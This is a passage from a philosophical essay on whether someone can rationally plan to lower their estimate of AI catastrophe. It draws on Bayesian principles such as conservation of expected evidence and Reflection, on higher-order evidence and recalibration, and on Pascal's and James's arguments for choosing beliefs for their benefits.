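A bookmaker might also try to profit from the expected rise in Haley's credence. Before the search, he buys a ticket from her for $50 that pays $100 on heads, and afterwards he sells it back at whatever price she then considers fair. He makes about $8 on average, and side bets on her later credence could make that profit certain. Dorst's guarantee doesn't cover this scheme, because the resale price isn't fixed in advance. But that price would reveal how the coin landed. In Dorst's model, the fair price is $67 only when Haley has missed a word, so if she understood the model and saw that price, she should become certain of heads.

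The same problem arises if Haley notices that her credence is 67%. If she were sure that this was the rational credence, she could conclude that there was a word. Dorst answers that she can know her credence and still doubt that it is rational. His exception therefore applies only to people who doubt that they have judged the evidence correctly.

Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, accepts that rational people can sometimes bias their own inquiries, but argues that this has a drawback. In his example, someone is 99% sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. They think there is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. If the wall is white, they still learn from the smell that it is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood, but they can't tell that they learned nothing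 from looking. Their credence that the wall is red sandalwood rises to about 99.5%. It rises to the same level if the wood is perfumed, and to 100% if the wall is what it seems. They could therefore be certain beforehand that looking and smelling would make them more confident.

Das proves that for every inquiry that is guaranteed to raise a credence, there is some decision that the person should make before inquiring, even if the evidence is free. His method applies easily to a planner who is certain to lower their estimate from 20% to 10% between June and August. Suppose they can choose between $85 for sure and a ticket that pays $100 if there is no catastrophe, and that they would be around to collect. In June, they value the ticket at $80 and should take the cash. In August, they will value it at $90 and choose the ticket, which by their June estimate costs them $5. They should therefore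 choose in June if they can.

Das discusses guaranteed changes, while Dorst's word search changes Haley's credence only on average. Dorst's original standard rules out a guaranteed fall from 20% to 10%, because the planner in June wouldn't trust the later estimate to guide their decisions.

### Whether the planner can use the exception

Evidence about AI catastrophe may well be ambiguous. The arguments are long, capable people disagree about them, and a careful reader can finish one without knowing how much it should change their estimate. If Dorst is right, the planner may be able to expect their estimate to drift somewhat over the summer, and that drift could be rational.

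Ambiguous evidence can lower the planner's average estimate, but the planner still can't count on reaching 10%. Under Dorst's original standard, the chance of success is at most 89%, the same ceiling that Davis proved for ordinary evidence.

To be surer than that, they would need something like Haley's forgetting. They would have to forget the details of each argument and remember only how far it had moved them, as many people do when they read. But they can see in June that the result wouldn't be trustworthy. If they are 95% sure of ending at 10% or below, they are above the ceiling, so they must already think their final estimate will be too low.

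The planner's motive matters too. Dorst's argument is most convincing for someone who always checks whichever essay they expect to teach them most. He allows that practical motives might influence the choice, since checking either essay should improve accuracy. But he concedes that someone choosing a policy for their whole life would expect to be more accurate if they didn't check selectively. The planner is choosing a policy for the whole summer, so they have the same reason to reject selective checking.

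A planner who wants to avoid the drift can check the soothing essays as carefully as the alarming ones. Dorst cites studies in which people still favoured their own side when told to be accurate or unbiased, but not when they were led to examine both sides equally. A planner who is much better at finding flaws in alarming essays could also give the soothing ones to a friend who is good at finding flaws in those.

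## Correcting an estimate already known to be too high

If the evidence is ambiguous, the planner might reasonably expect their estimate to fall a little over the summer, but finding a mistake can justify a much larger reduction immediately.

Suppose the planner reached 20% by multiplying three figures: an 80% chance that AI as capable as people would arrive in time to matter, a 50% chance that people would then give it enough control to do permanent harm, and a 50% chance that this would end in catastrophe. In June they happen to reread their old notes and find that the last figure was 30%, which they had misread as 50%. The product is then 12%, and they should adopt that estimate immediately.

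*Recalibration* means changing an estimate because there is reason to think the method behind it is faulty. The objection to the planner's resolution does not apply to recalibration, for reasons that depend on the mistake. If the planner multiplied the figures wrongly, their credences were never consistent with each other, and conservation of expected evidence applies only to consistent credences. If they misread the note, their credences were consistent but relied on a wrong figure. When they discover the misreading, they learn something new about their estimate and respond to it as they would to any other evidence.

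Conservation of expected evidence still applied to them before they opened the notes, so they could plan to check their figures but couldn't plan to find that 20% was too high.

### How far to move before the check is done

People often know that an estimate is wrong before they know by how much. Suppose the planner remembers raising several figures slightly to be on the safe side, but not by how much. The increases added between 0 and 10 points to the total, with an expected value of 5. Working out the actual amount will take until August.

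The planner should move to 15% now. The finished check could leave them anywhere from 10% to 20%, but the possible results average 15%, so they should expect no further change on average. The check could still raise their estimate, from 15% to 19% if the additions come to only 1 point. A planner who moves to 15% in June and still expects to drop another 5 points in August has counted the same error twice.

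The planner's estimate should still be 15% if the additions were equally likely to total zero or the full 10 points, even though they know the check will end at 10% or 20%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, some philosophers dislike this kind of averaging because it forces someone who is unsure which credence is right to adopt one precise figure. But the planner can hold a credence of 15% and remain unsure how large their error was, so they still have a reason to finish the check.

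Now suppose the planner knows only that they entered at least one figure incorrectly. If the total is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low, the expected correction is zero, so they should stay at 20% until they find the mistake.

Not knowing the direction of an error is a reason to keep an estimate only if the possible corrections, in percentage points, average to zero. Suppose the planner's estimate is 20%, and they think it is equally likely to be double the right figure or half of it. The right figure is then either 10% or 40%, which averages 25%, so the planner should raise their estimate before the check. Someone with an estimate of 1% who discovers that their method is very unreliable will often be in this position, because the right figure can be many points higher but at most one point lower.

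### What a record of past forecasts can show

Forecasters can discover an error of method by checking their past forecasts against what happened. They are *well calibrated* if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, the things they call 60% likely about 60% of the time, and so on. Suppose the planner has recorded forecasts for years, including 50 at 20%. About 10 of those should have come true, but only 5 did.

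If the forecasts were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 5% of the time. The figure is about 11% if equally large misses in the other direction are also counted. If all 50 forecasts concerned a single election, one surprise could have made most of them wrong, and the record would be much weaker evidence.

This doesn't mean there is only a 5% chance that the planner is well calibrated, because that chance depends on what they believed about their forecasting before they counted. Suppose they thought they were probably well calibrated and, if not, were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate.

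| How often the planner's 20% forecasts come true | Credence before counting | Chance of exactly 5 out of 50 | Credence after counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 20% | 18.5% | 67% |
| 20% of the time | 60% | 3.0% | 32% |
| 30% of the time | 20% | 0.06% | 0.2% |

The planner should now think that a forecast they would have made at 20% has about a 13% chance of coming true. This is higher than the 10% rate in the notebook because some of the shortfall may be bad luck. Before they counted, the average over the three possibilities was 20%, so they had no reason to expect the notebook to lower their estimate.

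But the planner can't simply replace their 20% for AI catastrophe with 13%. According to the Stanford entry, how well someone's confidence matches the facts varies with the subject, the circumstances and the level of confidence, and nobody lives long enough to measure it with certainty for any one question. The notebook might contain forecasts about football results and train strikes, which were settled within weeks. There is no comparable set of past AI catastrophes. Even old forecasts about human extinction would be useless for this purpose, since anyone alive to score them will find that none has come true.

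Suppose the planner thinks there is only a 20% chance that whatever spoiled the notebook forecasts also affects their estimate for AI. Their new estimate should be 0.2 × 13.3% + 0.8 × 20%, or 18.7%. If they raise that chance to 50%, the estimate falls to 16.6%. The second figure would be more reasonable if the 50 forecasts were all about frightening things, such as a lump being cancer or a war breaking out, because a habit of expecting the worst could easily affect the AI estimate too.

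A planner without a notebook might turn to research on how well people in general forecast, but that research could be a reason to raise the estimate instead of lowering it. Psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident when their confidence is high, as eyewitnesses often are. A planner who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% is 80% confident that there will be none, and if 80% is overconfident, the estimate of 20% is too low.

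The outcomes in the notebook must also come from something other than the planner's own opinions. The Stanford entry describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable, but who builds up an excellent record by marking a diagnosis as correct whenever he feels confident of it. The planner would do much the same if they reread their old worries about AI, decided without any outside evidence that most were exaggerated, and then used that judgment as evidence that they exaggerate.

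### A correction that went up

Carlsmith's move from 5% to more than 10% is a real example of recalibration. He decided that his original estimate was too low and added a note to his report saying so. He had given advanced AI systems a 65% chance of arriving, so his 5% total implied a 7.7% chance of catastrophe if they arrived. If he kept the 65%, a total above 10% raises that 7.7% to more than 15%.

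Someone whose estimate is 5% can coherently assign at most a 50% chance to it ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith asked whether he had received enough worrying evidence to justify such a large move. He thought it possible, but also that he might just have been wrong in 2021, in which case it was best to say "oops" and try to do better.

Carlsmith warns against correcting an estimate too slowly because of an earlier one. Someone might put the risk at one in five million and then, after some alarming demonstrations, find 20% more reasonable. Their earlier estimate implied at most a one-in-a-million chance that evidence would bring them to that view. They may be tempted to settle on something far below 20% to stay consistent with the old number. Carlsmith points out that the old number may have been far too low, and that the person probably never thought carefully about how it might change.

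He says that the same holds for people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, and it should hold for the planner too. But someone who wants a lower number may be tempted to say "oops", because it can excuse any change. Carlsmith's correction is easier to trust than most because anyone can repeat the division and he had no obvious reason to want the new estimate. The planner can at least let others check the correction by saying exactly what the mistake was and how many points it added to the estimate.

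### Thinking again without new evidence

Carlsmith could have seen the problem with his 5% by comparing two numbers he had already published, without learning anything new about AI. A perfect Bayesian would never need to make this comparison, because probability theory assumes that people already see every consequence of what they believe.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the gap with a computer whose program you know. You can't work out its output just by thinking if it depends on a coin toss you didn't see, but you can if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. Yet under the ordinary laws of probability, anyone who is sure that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally sure of every correct claim about the digits of pi.

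Real people aren't like that, so the planner might hope that the principle doesn't cover rethinking. If it doesn't, they could expect to lower their estimate just by spending the summer reviewing what they already know.

Garrabrant and colleagues studied an idealised reasoner that needs time to work things out. Each day, it sets a price for shares in mathematical claims. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a credence of 50%. Roughly speaking, they required that no trader with limited losses and an efficient method of calculation could make unlimited profits from these prices. This is a weaker version of the demand that nobody should be open to a Dutch book. They described a program that meets the requirement and proved a result called "no expected net update":

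P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) ≈ E<sub>n</sub>(P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>))

Here φ<sub>n</sub> is the claim being considered on day n, and f(n) is some later day. The left-hand side is the reasoner's credence in the claim on day n, and the right-hand side is the credence it expects, on day n, to have on day f(n). The sign ≈ means the gap between the two shrinks towards zero as n grows. So in the long run, the reasoner can't consider a claim unlikely while expecting further thought to make it look likely.

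In the simple case of the digit of pi, someone who hasn't calculated it should think there is a 50% chance that it is odd. They know that calculating it will move their estimate to 0% or 100%, but they have no reason to expect one more than the other.

The result doesn't prove that people must follow the same rule. It holds only in the long run, so the gap on any particular day could be large. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their program impractical. The result concerns endless sequences of mathematical claims, while the planner has one question about the real world. A person who has barely started thinking about AI may well have credences that aren't yet consistent with each other, like the reasoner on its first few days.

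However, it weakens the idea that rethinking is exempt from conservation of expected evidence because rethinking brings in no new evidence. This reasoner learns about the digits of pi only by thinking, apart from a slow supply of proven theorems, and it still comes to expect no change in its estimates on average. Unless the planner has already spotted a mistake, they should expect a summer of rethinking to leave their estimate unchanged on average.

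A related theorem is roughly that if the reasoner learned it would later consider a claim more than 95% likely, it would already give the claim at least 95%. This reasoner has no wish for any particular answer. If the planner will be at 10% in September because they wanted to be, the theorem gives them no reason to think 10% is right.

### Evidence about one's own judgement

In philosophy, *higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well someone has judged their other evidence. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) gives the example of a person who learns that their weather forecasts have been systematically too optimistic. They should become less confident of sunshine tomorrow, even though they have learned nothing new about tomorrow's weather. Similarly, a planner who learns that they systematically exaggerate dangers can have good reason to lower their estimate of AI catastrophe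 without learning anything new about AI.

In one of Christensen's examples, a volunteer solves an easy logic puzzle by reasoning that since all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that they put a drug in the volunteer's coffee that makes 80% of people get such puzzles badly wrong while feeling normal. Christensen thinks the volunteer should become much less sure of the answer, even if they happen to be immune and reasoned flawlessly. They have to set aside, or "bracket", conclusive reasons, because people whose reasoning the drug has ruined feel just as sure. A friend who didn't drink the coffee can stay certain of the same answer.

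Rereading the arguments for 20% and finding them convincing isn't a good answer to evidence that the planner is biased, because a biased planner would find them convincing too.

However, doubting one's judgement is different from doubting that there will be a catastrophe. When Christensen's medical resident learns that he has been awake for 36 hours, he lowers his probability that his diagnosis is right. A planner who learns that they arrived at 20% after a sleepless night has reason to distrust that number, but not yet to replace it with a lower one. They may have overlooked a hopeful argument or a frightening one. Unless they have evidence that tiredness makes them gloomier about AI, they should assume the error could be in either direction.

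Other influences have a more obvious direction. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, lists emotional ties to other people alongside lack of sleep, lack of oxygen and alcohol. Affection is likely to raise a parent's opinion of their child's singing, and a wish for comfort is likely to lower an estimate of catastrophe. The planner therefore has higher-order evidence against any lower estimate they reach while hoping for one.

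People can also learn about their judgement from those who disagree with them. Christensen describes two friends who work out their shares of restaurant bills in their heads and have been right equally often. When one gets $43 and the other $45, each should consider the two answers about equally likely. If the planner's sister estimates 10%, has the same information and has judged such things equally well in the past, they may each have a reason to move towards the other's estimate.

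White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own beliefs and other people's like the readings of two instruments. If a thermometer reads three degrees too high, its owner can still use it by subtracting three. But people who saw themselves this way could apparently never favour their own conviction over somebody else's without a prior reason to think themselves more reliable. White suggests that this restriction may not be as bad as it seems.

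On one simple version of the view, people's confidence in a conclusion they have drawn should match how reliable they expect to be. The Stanford entry reports an objection in which Anton and Ana see the same evidence. Anton judges it correctly, while Ana draws the opposite conclusion. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. Under this rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton gets no credit for having reasoned well.

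Sliwa and Horowitz (2015) propose in *Respecting All The Evidence* that both kinds of evidence should count. On their principle, Anton and Ana should both be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence actually supports. That seems fairer to Anton, but it's little help to Ana, who doesn't know that she has the evidence backwards. The planner may be in her position, but can still follow the more modest advice to correct for a bias and keep listening to the arguments, just as a thermometer that reads too high still shows when the room gets warmer.

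Whether a coherent person can doubt their own credence at all is also a puzzle. Suppose the planner is certain that their credence in the catastrophe is 20%. If they also gave it a 15% chance conditional on that fact, they would have two different credences in the same thing. One solution in the Stanford entry separates a person's credence from the objective chance that they are right when they hold it. Someone even slightly unsure what their credences are can then coherently think that their 20% usually corresponds to a chance of 15%. But they shouldn't stay at 20%, because 15% is now the better guide.

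Higher-order evidence can make a change of mind predictable. In a case adapted from Christensen, a scientist is 80% sure of a hypothesis on Sunday. An experiment on Monday will settle it, but she knows that somebody will drug her coffee at breakfast that day. The drug often ruins people's ability to weigh explanations and distorts their memory of what they used to think. On Monday she may have to lower her confidence to about 50%, whatever the experiment shows, because she can't trust her reading of it.

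On Sunday she can foresee that fall, but she has no reason to lower her credence yet, because the drug has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true. Christensen leaves open whether some formal rule could cover such cases, perhaps by counting the fact that it is now Monday as part of her evidence. The case doesn't help the planner, because expecting to distrust their reasoning in August is no reason to change their estimate in June.

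### Looking for errors on one side only

An estimate can end up wrong even if every correction made to it is right. Suppose the planner's 20% contains six small errors. Three each raise the estimate by 2 points and three each lower it by 2 points, so a complete check would leave it at 20%. But the planner wants relief and looks only for places where they were too pessimistic. They find all three, and their estimate falls from 20% to 18%, then 16%, then 14%. Reviewing these corrections one by one would not reveal the problem, because each is valid.

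The planner can avoid this by considering how many slips they should have expected to find. If they expected about three in each direction and find three that made the estimate too high, they should stay at 20%. If they search hard and find only one, they should raise the estimate to 24%, because correcting that slip takes off 2 points, but the three they should still expect in the other direction would add 6.

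Stopping early can have the same effect. Suppose the planner fixes slips of both kinds as they turn up, but stops as soon as the estimate drops below 20%. With these six slips in random order, they have a 75% chance of stopping at 18% and a 25% chance of finishing the check at 20%, so the average is 18.5%. The planner could stop reading random findings at 10% without biasing the result, because they gave each finding its proper weight. But here they would be ignoring that, when slips tend to cancel out, finding one that raised the estimate makes it more likely that the remaining slips lowered it.

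A subtler mistake is to check corrections that raise the estimate more carefully than those that lower it. Suppose the planner now has six possible corrections, three that would lower the estimate by 2 points each and three that would raise it by 2 points each. One in each group is wrong, and a second check would reveal the error. The planner accepts the three that lower the estimate immediately, because they look right, but checks the other three twice. They therefore subtract 6 points and add 4, finishing at 18% when the right answer is 20%.

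The planner can also get a biased result by choosing where to look. If they sorted their notebook into ten topics, each with 50 forecasts at 20%, there would be a 39% chance that 5 or fewer of the predicted events had happened in at least one topic, even if they were perfectly calibrated in every topic. They could then cite that topic as proof that they overestimate. They could also consult only friends whose estimates of AI catastrophe they know are lower than their own, and move a little towards each one.

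The planner can still start a check hoping for comfort, just as people worried about money go through their bank statements and sometimes find real overcharges. But that hope must not decide which errors the planner looks for or when they stop. They can list in advance everything they intend to check, and examine welcome corrections as hard as unwelcome ones. If they can't face looking for errors whose correction would raise their estimate, they can ask a friend to do it, and wait for the friend's results before settling on a new number.

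## Lowering the estimate through calm, forgetting or choice

A seaside holiday, therapy, anxiety medication or boredom with the subject might lower the planner's estimate without any reading or checking. A *non-evidential change* is a change of credence that comes from something other than evidence or better reasoning, such as a mood or a drug. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't cover these changes, so the planner can predict one without contradicting themselves. Suppose they know from past summers that two weeks by the sea halves their worst fears, and they are certain that this year's holiday will lower their estimate from 20% to 10%. The forecast may be accurate, but should they adopt 10% before the holiday begins?

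### Deferring to a future self

Under the Reflection principle, they should. In symbols, the principle is

P<sub>0</sub>(H | P<sub>1</sub>(H) = r) = r

Here P<sub>0</sub> is a person's credence now, P<sub>1</sub> is their credence at some later time, and r is any number. Their credence in H now, on the supposition that their later credence in H will be r, should be r. A planner who is certain in June that their credence will be 10% in September should therefore already have a credence of 10%, whether the later credence results from a panel's verdict or from a pill.

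Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument, but he also compared opinions to promises. Somebody who says "I promise to repay you, but there's only an even chance that I will" hasn't really promised anything. He thought that people who refuse to stand by their own future judgement fail to commit themselves in a similar way. In a later paper, van Fraassen (1995) generalised the principle without relying on betting. The general version requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions they think they might later hold. It rules out a present estimate of 20% for a planner who is sure that their estimate in September will be between 8% and 12%.

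The principle works well in ordinary life because people's later selves have usually read more and had longer to think. It fails when someone expects their later self to be worse informed or less sensible.

### Drugs, dinners and a persuasive magician

In the 1991 paper where he questioned the betting arguments, Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ, which makes people almost certain that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, someone who knows that they will take LSQ this evening should be almost certain this morning that they can fly, even though taking the drug is no evidence that they can.

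William Talbott published another counterexample in the same year. Someone is eating spaghetti, which they have for dinner 10% of the time. They expect to forget tonight's meal but remember how often they eat spaghetti, so their later credence that they ate it tonight will be 10%. Reflection would require them to adopt that credence now, while they are still eating the spaghetti.

Van Fraassen observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses knew that their song would make him want to steer towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast rather than treat that future wish as a reason to change course.

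In "Against Conditionalization" (1990), Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos argued that anyone who sees the loss coming will refuse the bets, so the bookmaker gives the planner no reason to adopt 10%. But philosophers had also used betting arguments to defend conditioning, and losing that defence as well is a lot to give up to avoid some odd conclusions about drugs.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, tries to keep conditioning and restrict Reflection. Under Briggs's Qualified Reflection, a person should defer to their future credence if they are certain that they will condition properly and that whatever they think they have learned will be true. Briggs proves this from the laws of probability and a few idealising assumptions, including that people always know their own credences. Someone who expects to take LSQ does not meet these conditions, because the drug will either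 make them more confident than their evidence warrants or convince them of false evidence. The diner does not meet them either, because conditioning properly requires remembering dinner.

Hardly anyone is completely certain of either thing. For everyone else, Briggs offers a second rule, Distorted Reflection:

P<sub>0</sub>(H | P<sub>1</sub>(H) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed the credence that their evidence will justify. Briggs applies the rule to Persi, a magician invented by Patrick Maher. Persi's friend is 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed. If Persi doesn't know, he will guess, and he is so eloquent that the friend will believe him completely either way. Suppose Persi will convince the friend that the coin landed heads. The friend's credence in heads, given this, should be 95%, because there is a 90% chance that Persi knows and a 5%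 chance that he guessed correctly. Here r is 100% and D is 5 percentage points.

The planner's D is negative if they suspect that their future estimate will be too low. Suppose they may take a pill over the summer that brings any estimate to 10%. Whether or not they take it, the summer's news is equally likely to justify 10% or 30%. If the planner learns in June that they will be at 10% in September, how much should their estimate change?

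If there is only a 10% chance that they will take the pill, their estimate should fall to 11.8%, because a figure of 10% in September would probably come from good news. With a 50% chance, it should fall to 16.7%, and with a 90% chance, to 19.5%. If they are certain to take the pill, they already know what their estimate will be in September, and should stay at 20%.

Someone who makes mistakes can still follow Reflection. Briggs discusses Rational Joe, a character from a 1994 paper by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock. Joe sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it, so his D is zero. The planner isn't like Joe, because they chose the fortnight by the sea knowing that any mistake it caused would lower their estimate.

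Briggs argues that a bookmaker's bets against people who foresee their own mistakes would reveal self-doubt, which is different from having incoherent beliefs. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that, without the assumption that people are infallible, such people don't face a certain loss at all if they always condition on what they learn.

Few philosophers now defend the original principle as a rule for ordinary people. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) accepts the consensus that imperfect reasoners needn't treat their future selves as authorities, but argues that this misses the principle's point. It connects the principle with what people do when they avow a belief, much as van Fraassen had compared opinions to promises. That may explain why it sounds odd to state an opinion and disown it at the same time, but it wouldn't show whether 10% or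 20% is the more accurate estimate of AI catastrophe.

### Which state judges better

The planner should adopt some of the fall in June only if they will judge their evidence better when they are calm. Briggs describes an agnostic considering William James University, where all the professors believe that people may choose their beliefs. The agnostic expects to become a believer in God if they enrol. They should defer to the believer they would become if they think the university would teach them to notice evidence they have been missing, but not if they think it would ruin their judgement. If they think it would do some of both, they should defer only partly.

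Therapy could affect the planner in any of these ways. A therapist might help them notice that they treat every headline as a new disaster, even when it repeats last week's news. That improves their reasoning, and if they already know the habit has inflated their estimate, they can correct the estimate today. Another therapist might teach them to breathe slowly whenever the subject comes up, which could lower the estimate just as much without giving them any evidence about what AI will do.

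Medication isn't necessarily like LSQ either. If panic makes the planner abandon every article after the first paragraph, a drug that lets them read to the end will probably make them a better judge. But they don't know what is in the remaining paragraphs, so better judgement alone gives them no reason to expect a lower estimate.

The planner might also look at how other frightened people have fared. Briggs adapts an example from Luc Bovens, in which a scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists like her come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason, within three months. Bovens uses the example to object to Reflection, because expecting contrary evidence seems different from having it. Briggs disagrees, and thinks the scientist should lower her confidence now if she expects to respond correctly to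 accurate evidence that isn't misleading.

Suppose the planner learned that most people whose estimate rises to 20% after reading a frightening book are back at 10% within three months. If they lowered their estimates because they had read good replies to the book, the planner should probably do the same now, before reading the replies. If their fright just wore off, the figures are evidence about how long fright lasts rather than about the risk from AI. Carlsmith points out that people can react surprisingly little to AI systems they once expected to find scary, partly because they still have ordinary problems like back pain when the systems arrive. This might mean that the fear was exaggerated, or only that people get used to things quickly.

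Carlsmith compares two frightened future selves and thinks only one deserves deference. Suppose someone with a phobia of flying puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million while sitting on the sofa, but expects to put it at one in a hundred during turbulence. They shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand, because they know that fear will cause the change. By contrast, Carlsmith tends to trust the future self who has seen advanced AI, because that person will have much more data. He also thinks that being close to something can teach a person what it means. For example, he would trust a soldier on the ground to know what a casualty is, even if a journalist has the accurate casualty count.

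He calls the choice a judgement call, and insists that anyone who would take a more frightened future self seriously must also be willing to listen to one who has seen advanced AI and finds it less scary than expected.

The planner won't have seen any new AI on the beach, so they can't use this reason for trusting their future self. Their best argument is that fear distorts their judgment in June, when they lie awake at two in the morning with the news, as it does a phobic passenger's in turbulence, and that they will judge better once they are calm in September. But Carlsmith also describes young men who leave for war among flags and smiling relatives, with no gut-level expectation of the trenches. The planner's calm on the beach could be mistaken in the same way. Accident statistics show that the phobic passenger is wrong, but nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophe. The planner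 could at least check whether their old forecasts on other frightening subjects were more accurate when they were calm than when they were anxious.

### Trusting the calm estimate partly

Partial trust is normal. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) distinguishes experts and gurus, to whom people should defer entirely, from fakes and fools, whom they should ignore. Friends, other advisers, and a person's own past and future selves fall in between.

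Suppose the planner is certain that the holiday will bring them to 10%, and that they will learn nothing relevant to AI while they are away. They are 60% confident that the calm estimate is the right reading of the evidence they already have, and 40% confident that the anxious one is. Their estimate now should be

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

So they should lower their estimate to 14% before they leave. They can still predict that they will come home at 10%, but they don't endorse the last 4 percentage points of the drop. In the terms of Distorted Reflection, r is 10% and D is minus 4 points.

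Repeating the calculation from the new figure would be a mistake. A planner at 14% who gives 60% of the weight to 10% and the rest to 14% gets 11.6%. Another round gives about 10.6%, and a few more bring the estimate close to 10%. Each round counts the same doubt again, because the original 14% already includes all the trust the planner has in their calm judgement.

They also can't choose how much to trust the calm estimate based on the answer they want. Their overall estimate should be 11% if they have 90% confidence in the calm estimate, and 18% if they have 20% confidence in it. A planner who settles on 90% confidence because 11% sounds bearable is still thinking wishfully, but about how much to trust the calm estimate.

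When they get home, 10% will seem obviously right and 14% will seem like the product of a bad month. They predicted this feeling in June, so it isn't new evidence. Before they go, they could write themselves a note explaining why they only partly trusted the calm estimate. If they have learned nothing else relevant by September, they should try to stay at 14%, however gloomy the note sounds.

### Forgetting the reasons

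A holiday can also lower the estimate by making the planner forget. Suppose their 20% depends on one technical argument, without which they would be at 10%. By September, they may have forgotten the argument, and 10% could then be a reasonable estimate given what they still remember. In June they still know the argument, so expecting to be at 10% in September gives them no reason to adopt that estimate now.

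Forgetting the argument may not be enough to lower the estimate. If the planner remembers in September that they once read something carefully and came away with an estimate of 20%, that memory is evidence that the argument had some merit. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) adds a similar backward-looking principle to van Fraassen's forward-looking one, to cover forgetting and other unfavourable changes. The forgetful diner can sensibly look back in this way because they knew what was on the plate while they were eating it. The planner would have similar grounds for trusting their June estimate, unless they also forgot the number or had reason to think they had reached it badly.

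Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which a person loses confidence without forgetting anything. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will go to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace their memories of the journey with memories of mountains. A traveller crossing the mountains can see them and should be certain of the route. On arrival, though, they should be only 50% sure, because they would have the same memories either way. Similarly, a planner who read a genuine leaked report in June could lose confidence in it by September, after seeing so many convincing forgeries that they can't tell whether the report they remember was real.

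People might use forgetting to manufacture evidence. Salow imagines somebody who asks a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular, knowing that they will have forgotten the request by then. The planner could ask their sister to mention next summer that the experts have all calmed down. If the planner had forgotten the request by then, her remark would sound like honest news. But the planner knows now that the remark will be worthless as evidence, because they arranged it.

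### Pascal's advice and James's climber

So far, the planner has been asking which estimate is more accurate. They might instead accept that their evidence supports 20% and still want to believe 10%, because believing 20% makes them miserable.

Blaise Pascal gave the most famous advice on acquiring a belief for its benefits. He argued in the *Pensées*, published in 1670, that belief in God was the best bet because the possible reward was infinite. For readers who accepted the argument but still couldn't believe, he advised copying people who had once been in the same position, by taking holy water and having masses said, and said belief would follow. Someone trying to lower their estimate of AI catastrophe in the same way might pay into a pension, plan a trip for 2040 and stop refreshing the news, hoping eventually to think like someone whose estimate is 10%.

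In his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", the philosopher William James defended letting hopes and fears settle a question that a person can't avoid and can't decide on intellectual grounds, provided that it matters a great deal and they could seriously believe either answer. He also pointed out that some beliefs help to make themselves true. People who trust that a new acquaintance likes them behave more warmly, and so become easier to like. Elsewhere, he described a mountain climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap and is more likely to make it if he believes he can.

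The climber's belief can be consistent with the evidence. Suppose he would have a 60% chance of making the leap if he doubted himself and a 90% chance if he were 90% confident. Once he becomes 90% confident, his estimate is correct. If he knows beforehand that he will be able to talk himself into that confidence, he should already put his chance at 90%.

The planner's estimate has almost no influence on whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2050. If the chance is 20% while they are frightened, it will still be 20% when they feel better. An AI safety researcher might do slightly better work with more hope, but might also work less hard if the danger seemed smaller, so it is unclear whether lowering their estimate would reduce the risk or increase it.

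James's argument applies much better to the planner's beliefs about themselves. Believing "I can get through this summer without falling apart" may help make it true, and the planner can believe it however likely they think catastrophe is.

James's condition that the intellect can't decide is also harder to meet with credences than with plain beliefs. Someone who must choose between "there will be a catastrophe" and "there won't" may feel that the evidence leaves them free to pick. But a credence of 20% already expresses uncertainty about which is true. To lower it to 10%, the planner would need a further argument that the evidence allows 10% as much as 20%. If it did, they could perhaps choose the more comfortable figure without ignoring any evidence, but they couldn't claim that the evidence favoured it over the old one.

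### What a comfortable belief costs

The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker modeled this kind of choice in "Optimal Expectations" (2005). People in the model enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now. They also act on their beliefs, so optimism leads them to make worse decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker found that the belief that best balances these effects is typically a little too optimistic, because a little extra optimism noticeably improves a person's mood and barely affects their decisions.

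Suppose the planner's evidence supports an estimate of 20%, and each percentage point of their estimate gives them two bad days a year. Lowering the estimate to 10% would reduce their bad days from 40 a year to 20.

The planner also makes many choices that depend on the estimate, such as how much to save for old age and how much to give to AI safety work. Each choice has a break-even estimate, at which the options are equally good. Someone whose estimate is 2 points too low gets wrong only the choices whose break-even estimate lies between 18% and 20%, and these mistakes do little harm because the options were nearly equal. If their estimate is 4 points too low, they make about twice as many mistakes, each about twice as harmful on average, so the total harm is about four times as great. Suppose the total harm from an estimate 2 points too low is equivalent to one bad day a year.

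| Estimate the planner adopts | Bad days saved each year | Cost of worse decisions, in bad days | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 16% | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 14% | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 12% | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 25 | −5 |

The best estimate is 16%. At 10%, which was the planner's target, they would be worse off than if they had stayed at 20%.

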